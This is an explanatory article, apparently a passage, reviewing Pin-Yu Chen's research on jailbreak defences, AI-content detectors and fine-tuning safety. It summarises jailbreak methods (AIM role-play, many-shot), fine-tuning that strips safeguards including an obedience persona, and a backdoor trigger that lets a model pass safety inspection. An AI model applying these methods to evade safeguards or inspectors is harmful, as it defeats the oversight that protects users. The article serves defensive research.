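To measure the trade-off, Chen's paper compares eight conditions on Vicuna-7B-V1.5, including one with no defence. The researchers attacked the model with 100 harmful requests, using GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, AIM and many-shot jailbreaking. In PAIR and TAP, one language model writes and refines jailbreaks for another. AIM is a prompt telling the chatbot to play an amoral character, and many-shot jailbreaking puts a series of invented conversations, in which an assistant complies, before the real request. The researchers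 used Llama Guard 2 to classify whether each attack had worked. To measure capability, they used GPT-4 to compare the protected model's answers to ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model.

The seven defences work in different ways:

- A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, as it does many GCG strings.
- Self Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly.
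- Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and checks whether the model would refuse what remains.
- SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of the prompt and combines the results.
- Semantic Smoothing does the same with reworded copies.
- Gradient Cuff measures how fragile the model's willingness to answer is.
- Token Highlighter finds the words that do most to make the model agree, and weakens their influence.

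Token Highlighter, also from Chen's group, calculates how much each word's embedding affects the probability that the answer will begin "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." It then shrinks the embeddings of the most influential words and lets the model answer the weakened prompt. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) note that this calculation needs only one query to the model. Gradient Cuff can need 110, since it collects ten answers for the original embedding and ten for each of ten altered versions.

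Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter best balanced safety and capability, greatly reducing successful attacks while keeping the model about as capable. Semantic Smoothing stopped more attacks than either, but it cut the model's win rate against a comparison model on ordinary questions by more than half. Chen considered Token Highlighter the most efficient choice.

These results come from the group that developed both winners, and the model, Vicuna-7B-V1.5, is dated because it builds on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Chen chose Vicuna partly because its safety alignment was "mediocre". A defence has more room to improve such a model than a model that already refuses most attacks.

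Other researchers have since tested Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model but also old by late 2026. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that Gradient Cuff reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 23.7% to 14.8%. It also blocked 8.3% of the ordinary prompts in one collection, the highest rate there of any guardrail they tested. A threshold that blocks 5% of one set of prompts may therefore block more of another. In the illustration above, a rate of 8.3% would mean about 8,300 false alarms.

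Gradient Cuff was also slow. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that it added almost 40 seconds per prompt on a model that otherwise took less than one second. They were promoting a faster detector of their own, but Wang and colleagues also found that Gradient Cuff caused one of the longest delays. Hu and colleagues had suggested processing the queries in parallel, and reported that ten times as many queries then took only 1.3 times as long.

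### Detecting AI-generated images and text

Chen uses the same idea of sensitivity to test images. *RIGID* (He, Chen and Ho, 2024) adds a little random noise to an image and uses DINOv2, an existing vision model, to turn the original and the noisy copy into embeddings. It then calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Real images tend to score higher than AI-generated ones. Chen attributes this to DINOv2 having learned only from real images, which makes its embeddings of them less sensitive to noise.

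RIGID needs no training and no examples of fakes. Users can set the threshold so that, say, 95% of real images pass, which controls the false positive rate. The share of fakes it catches still depends on how those fakes react to noise.

In Chen's paper, RIGID scores 0.867 AUROC on a test with real photographs from ImageNet and 0.877 on pictures of bedrooms, but only 0.735 on deepfakes, the kind of content Chen uses to illustrate misuse. AEROBLADE, a rival method that measures how accurately another model can reconstruct an image, scores much lower on the same tests, at 0.593, 0.595 and 0.526.

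Averages can also hide failures on particular image generators. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) built their own version of RIGID and tested it on images from seven generators. At one noise level, it scored 0.931 on BigGAN images but 0.408 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, which is worse than chance. After the noise was added, the Stable Diffusion images had an average similarity of 0.957, compared with 0.947 for real photographs, the reverse of what RIGID assumes. With less noise, all seven scores were above 0.5, although Stable Diffusion reached only 0.534. To choose the right noise level, a user would need examples from the generators being tested, which RIGID was supposed to make unnecessary.

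Text detectors also have to handle AI-generated text that a second language model has paraphrased. RADAR, which Hu, Chen and Ho developed in 2023, uses adversarial learning to train a detector for this. A paraphraser rewrites AI-generated text and gets a reward when the detector classifies the result as human writing. The detector learns from human text, the original AI text and the paraphrases. Training alternates between the paraphraser and the detector until the detector stops improving on separate test data.

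Chen's paper compares RADAR with six other detectors on text from eight language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had no part in training any of the detectors, then paraphrased the AI-generated text. Four of the results were:

| Detector | AUROC before paraphrasing | AUROC after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| DetectGPT | 0.864 | 0.434 |
| OpenAI's detector | 0.900 | 0.627 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.651 |

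DetectGPT compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly reworded versions. After the AI text was paraphrased, DetectGPT rated human writing as more likely to be AI-generated than the AI text. RADAR's performance hardly changed, though four of the other detectors had performed better than RADAR on the original text.

Chen writes that every detector except RADAR got worse, but the table shows that the entropy method improved from slightly worse than chance to 0.651. This method measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word. RADAR still scored well above the other detectors, so the main conclusion stands. However, that conclusion applies to only one paraphraser, and in *RADAR* (2023) Hu, Chen and Ho thank two people for examples that weaken their detector.

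### Limits and open challenges

The error rates of a jailbreak detector measure its agreement with a judge. If both miss harmful requests in a rare language, those requests do not count as errors. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects more generally that whether an output is unsafe is "inherently subjective" and that nobody can formally prove that an AI judge is correct. Comparing several judges, as Hu and colleagues did, can show how much a result depends on the choice of judge, but all of them may share a bias.

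Wang and colleagues found that most guardrails let over 90% of attacks succeed when an automated attacker adapted its approach over several turns of conversation.

Some harms can't be detected in any single input or output. An attacker can split a forbidden request into several questions that each look harmless, so a detector that reads one prompt at a time has no basis for flagging them. Chen's framework could treat the whole conversation as the input x. Wang and colleagues tested three guardrails that use the conversation's history. The attack they tested succeeded 22.7% of the time without a guardrail and between 10.7% and 22.3% of the time with these guardrails. Even a perfect test of conversations would miss someone who spread the questions over several accounts, or a disinformation campaign made up of individually harmless posts.

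Chen presents the framework as a beginning and lists four open challenges. One is to extend it to models that combine text, images and other kinds of data, which give attackers more ways to attack. Another is to cover agents that act on a user's behalf, including robots, where Chen thinks methods from control engineering may help. Of the four, this challenge is closest to the problem of harm that builds up over many steps. Chen also wants guardrails that need less computation and memory and can work in real time, which would address the delays of Gradient Cuff. The last is the theoretical challenge of finding the fundamental limits of AI safety, including what alignment training can achieve. Chen leaves the accuracy of judges off the list, calling it an important topic but outside the scope of the paper.

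## What does Chen say AI companies should do?

Chen advises AI companies on the risks of fine-tuning, the choice among defences and the limits of watermarks. Most of this advice appears in Chen's October 2025 slides and the closing discussion of Chen's 2026 paper on computational safety. Jailbreak detectors guard models whose parameters stay the same, but many companies also let customers fine-tune their models, which changes the parameters and can remove the safeguards.

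### Test the model again after fine-tuning

Chen asks in the slides whether a fine-tuned model is as safe as the original. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, including Chen, had shown in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that it may be far less safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. The instructions covered 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst rating.

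| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten examples of obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples gave the model a new name, "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and had it carry out only harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged these examples. Alpaca contains about 50,000 instructions and answers, and its users normally want only a more helpful model. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may undo some of the model's safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness.

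The figures show that a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how safe a customised version is. Today's fine-tuning services may respond differently, because both models are old and the researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

Qi and colleagues therefore recommend running an automated safety test after fine-tuning and not releasing any model that fails. The test should catch accidental damage, but an attacker can prepare for it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful instructions, each followed by three meaningless words, and 100 examples of the model refusing ordinary harmful requests. The resulting model gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of the test instructions, but to 63.3% when the three words were added. This is a backdoor like those in image classifiers, and an inspector who does not know the trigger would probably pass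 the model.

### Safe LoRA

Chen's slides also include methods for preventing or repairing the damage. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, adapted a popular technique called LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small update to some of its layers and leaving the original parameters alone. Chen is a co-author. Safe LoRA corrects the update after training, in three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract the parameters of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the aligned model. The difference, V, represents what alignment changed.
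2. Project the fine-tuning update, ΔW, onto the directions that V contains, and measure the cosine similarity between the update and its projection.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace the update with its projection. Otherwise, keep it.

Suppose a layer has only two parameters and alignment moved them in the direction (1, 0). A customer's fine-tuning produces the update (0.2, 1). Its projection onto that direction is (0.2, 0), and the similarity between the update and its projection is 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.20. This is below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so with that threshold Safe LoRA would replace the update with (0.2, 0). An update of (1, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.98 and would stay unchanged.

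In the toy example, Safe LoRA would not correct an update of (−1, 0), even though it moves the model straight back towards its unaligned state. The update lies on the alignment line, so its projection is identical to it. Real layers have far more dimensions, and ordinary fine-tuning may rarely produce such an update, but an attacker who knew about the defence could aim for one. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt to the method.

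In their own tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 95.8% of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA reduced this to 3.0%, the same as before fine-tuning, without extra training or data. In a more realistic test, they mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Safe LoRA reduced the rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the model's summaries were almost as good as without it.

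By contrast, a later paper, *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), reports that on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Safe LoRA left only about 5% of answers safe after training on harmful examples, hardly better than no defence. The paper attributes this to the training having changed the parameters very little, so the projection had little to correct. The two papers used different models and ways of judging answers, so neither result disproves the other, and a company would have to test Safe LoRA on its own model.

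### Does a guard model "almost solve" the problem?

*Shape it Up!* introduces the method about which Chen makes the boldest claim in the slides, that it "almost solves the safety challenge in LLM fine-tuning". A guard model, which is a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, reads each training answer a few words at a time. At each point it estimates the probability, V, that the answer so far is safe. The paper calls this the STAR score. It then sets the training loss for each piece of the answer:

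loss = V × (imitation loss) + (1 − V) × λ × (divergence from the original model)

The imitation loss falls as the model learns to reproduce the example. The divergence grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the original, aligned model, and λ scales the weight given to it. With λ = 0.5, a passage with a score of 0.9 gives imitation a weight of 0.9 and divergence a weight of 0.05. If the score drops to 0.1, the weights become 0.1 and 0.45, so the model mostly learns to stay close to the original. Because each passage has its own score, the model can learn from some parts of an answer and ignore others.

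The hardest test used only harmful training examples. GPT-4o then judged what percentage of the model's answers to two collections of harmful requests were safe:

| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75% | 90% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5% | 3% |
| Safe LoRA | 5% | 4% |
| Removing examples the guard flags | 56% | 79% |
| STAR-guided training | 72% | 89% |

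STAR-guided training restored nearly all the safety that fine-tuning had removed, and the model's scores on general knowledge hardly changed. The method also worked well when harmful examples made up 5% of a set of maths problems, and when the attacker ended each harmful answer with a sentence saying that it contained nothing harmful, a trick that defeated simple filtering. So "almost solves" is well supported if the aim is to keep a model as safe as it was before fine-tuning. But this model was not very safe to begin with, and after STAR-guided training it still gave unsafe answers to 28% of the HEx-PHI requests.

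The claim is weaker for training data that looks harmless. *Shape it Up!* proves an upper limit on the share of harmful answers:

harm after fine-tuning ≤ harm before + √(2ε) + δ

Here ε is the average divergence from the original model, and δ is the guard's worst-case rate of missing harmful passages. If the original model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, ε is 0.005, and δ is 3%, then the limit is 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%. But the training loss holds ε down only where the guard gives a low score. The ten obedience examples contain nothing a guard would flag, so they should score close to 1, and the method would then amount to ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's experiments included neither those examples nor Alpaca. They covered six open models with one to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

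Chen notes that an additional guard model requires extra computing time. The amount is modest, as scoring 100 harmful examples took about 26 seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes another defence, for models that write code.

### Why some training data does more damage

If harmless data can weaken safeguards, a provider needs a way to predict which data will. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), again including Chen, studied the data that developers use for safety alignment. They suspected that safeguards are more fragile when the customer's data resembles it.

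To test this, they trained their own chatbots from Llama 2's base model. They used the 5,000 alignment examples most similar to a customer's dataset to make some chatbots safe, and the 5,000 least similar for others. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter versions were about equally safe. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, those aligned with similar examples gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of harmful requests, compared with 39.7% for the others. When the researchers also mixed some safety examples into Alpaca, the figures were 27.7% and 17.3%, about the largest gap they found.

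Similarity therefore seems to matter, but explains only part of the damage. Without the added safety examples, a chatbot that learned from all 7,774 alignment examples did better than either, at 32.3%. In one exception, after training on 100 explicitly harmful examples with no other defence, the chatbot with the least similar alignment data was slightly less safe, with 69.7% unsafe answers against 67.0%.

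Hsiung and colleagues recommend that providers compare a customer's data with the alignment data of several models, then fine-tune the model whose alignment data is least similar. They also advise keeping alignment data confidential, because an attacker who has it could write fine-tuning examples that resemble it.

### Choose defences by "safety budget"

For protection against jailbreaks, Chen tells providers that no single solution suits everyone. They should ask how much capability they will give up for safety, which Chen calls the "safety budget", and what limits their service has on computing and speed. Chen compares three methods:

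| Defence | What it works on | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive Prompt Patch | The text of the query | Low: no extra query |
| Token Highlighter | The query's embedding | Medium: one extra query and a gradient calculation |
| Gradient Cuff | The query's embedding | High: several extra queries, but no gradient calculation |

The access each defense needs (middle column) may determine a company's choice before computation becomes a factor. A company that rents a chatbot through an online service can usually change only the text it sends, so of the three it could use only Defensive Prompt Patch. A company that runs its own model can use any of them. If it receives a million prompts a day, Gradient Cuff could require up to 110 million queries a day for detection alone, while Token Highlighter would require one million.

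The comparison helps rule methods out but is less useful for making the final choice, because all three methods come from Chen's own group and the table does not show how many attacks each one stops or how many legitimate requests it disrupts. How much computation a defence should use also depends on what a successful jailbreak could do. A provider might accept a fast defence for a chatbot that suggests recipes and a slow one for an agent that can transfer money.

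### Do not rely on watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its text, pictures or sound so that a detector can recognise them later. Chen objects that only responsible providers will add watermarks. Someone who wants to deceive people can train or choose a generator that adds none. Chen's paper therefore describes watermarking as a "partial and somewhat limited solution" and calls for detectors that work without it.

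Suppose 1,000 fake pictures are circulating, 700 from services that add watermarks and 300 from a generator that does not. A perfect watermark detector finds the 700 and never flags a real photograph, but it cannot tell the other 300 from real photographs, so the absence of a watermark does not show whether a picture is real. Those 300 probably include most of the pictures made to deceive people.

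A watermark's presence is still good evidence that content is AI-generated, and detectors make mistakes too. RIGID, the image detector from Chen's group, was weakest on deepfakes and wrongly flags some real photographs. Chen's argument is a reason for companies to use detectors as well as watermarks, but not to stop adding watermarks.

### Will safety become the main difference between models?

Chen also predicts in the slides that models will soon be similar in capability because their developers use common data sources, which makes risk management "the key differentiator". DEEC reports the same conclusion from Chen's talk in Lisbon. In the 2026 paper, Chen goes further and writes that the performance of leading models "approaches saturation", which Chen attributes to similar data and network designs.

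Different companies' models can become alike while still improving. If two models score 150 and 151 one year and 164 and 165 the next, their scores are nearly identical in both years, but both models have improved a great deal.

Chen's evidence for levelling off is a plateau on standard benchmarks, but the paper gives no figures for it. Scores on any one benchmark stop rising once models answer nearly everything correctly, even if the models keep improving at harder work. Two models that both score close to 100% may also differ widely on that harder work.

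Common data and designs may make models alike, but companies' own choices about alignment and later training can make them differ widely in safety, even when they come from one company. *Shape it Up!* reports that, before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe answers to 97% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, while the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so for only 62%. Safety could therefore set models apart, as Chen predicts, whether or not their capabilities converge.

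Even if models did become equally capable, customers might choose between them on price or speed. To choose on safety, they would need a way to compare it, and measured safety varies a good deal with the judge and the attacks used to test it.

### Safety as a public good

Chen describes safety as a "new arms race" among AI companies, but does not want it to remain one. The 2026 paper argues that safety should be a public good, which companies and researchers advance through open science and international collaboration. One company's excellent safeguards do little to protect the public if a criminal can download another model that is almost as capable and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

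The argument conflicts with Chen's prediction, though, because a company that sells its products on their safety has a commercial reason to keep its best methods secret. Openness also conflicts with Hsiung and colleagues' advice to keep alignment data secret. Companies could follow that advice and still be open by publishing their methods and test results but withholding the data. Chen's group has published the code for Safe LoRA.

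Chen's long-term goal is to "use AI to govern AI". An AI system, which Chen calls a Safety Generalist, would find, reduce and evaluate risks by itself, "with human oversight as a controllable knob". The main argument for this is that people cannot read every prompt or training example. STAR-guided training is already a small example, since one model supervises what another learns.

The governing model's mistakes then become the system's mistakes. In the *Shape it Up!* experiments, one guard model missed 3% of the harmful training examples and another missed 18%. Using the second as a simple filter reduced the share of safe answers on AdvBench from 79% to 56%. If people review only what the guard flags, they never see the examples it missed, so they would also have to check some of the material it approved. Chen does not say who should set the knob, or how low they may set it.

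### Catastrophic risk and the law

In a disclaimer on a slide about how AI risks evolve, Chen writes, "I am not suggesting that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons," but does not say how dangerous AI is. Chen takes no position on human extinction or a pause in AI development in the slides or the 2026 paper, and mentions the European Union's AI Act in both without supporting or opposing it.

Chen observes that companies build complex systems first and learn to use them safely later, fixing problems as they go. In response, Chen calls for more scientific rigour. The paper calls computational safety "a critical prerequisite" for developing and deploying safe AI, but sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

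The legal proposals in Qi and colleagues are more specific, but they come from all seven authors, not just Chen. The authors suggest that licences for open models could require anyone who fine-tunes one to pass certain safety checks before releasing the result. They also warn legislators that testing a model before its first release is not enough if customers can change it afterwards. In 2023 it was unclear who, if anyone, would be legally responsible if a customer's fine-tuning removed a safeguard and the model then caused harm. Qi and colleagues advise a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren to invest as much in safety as the original developer did.
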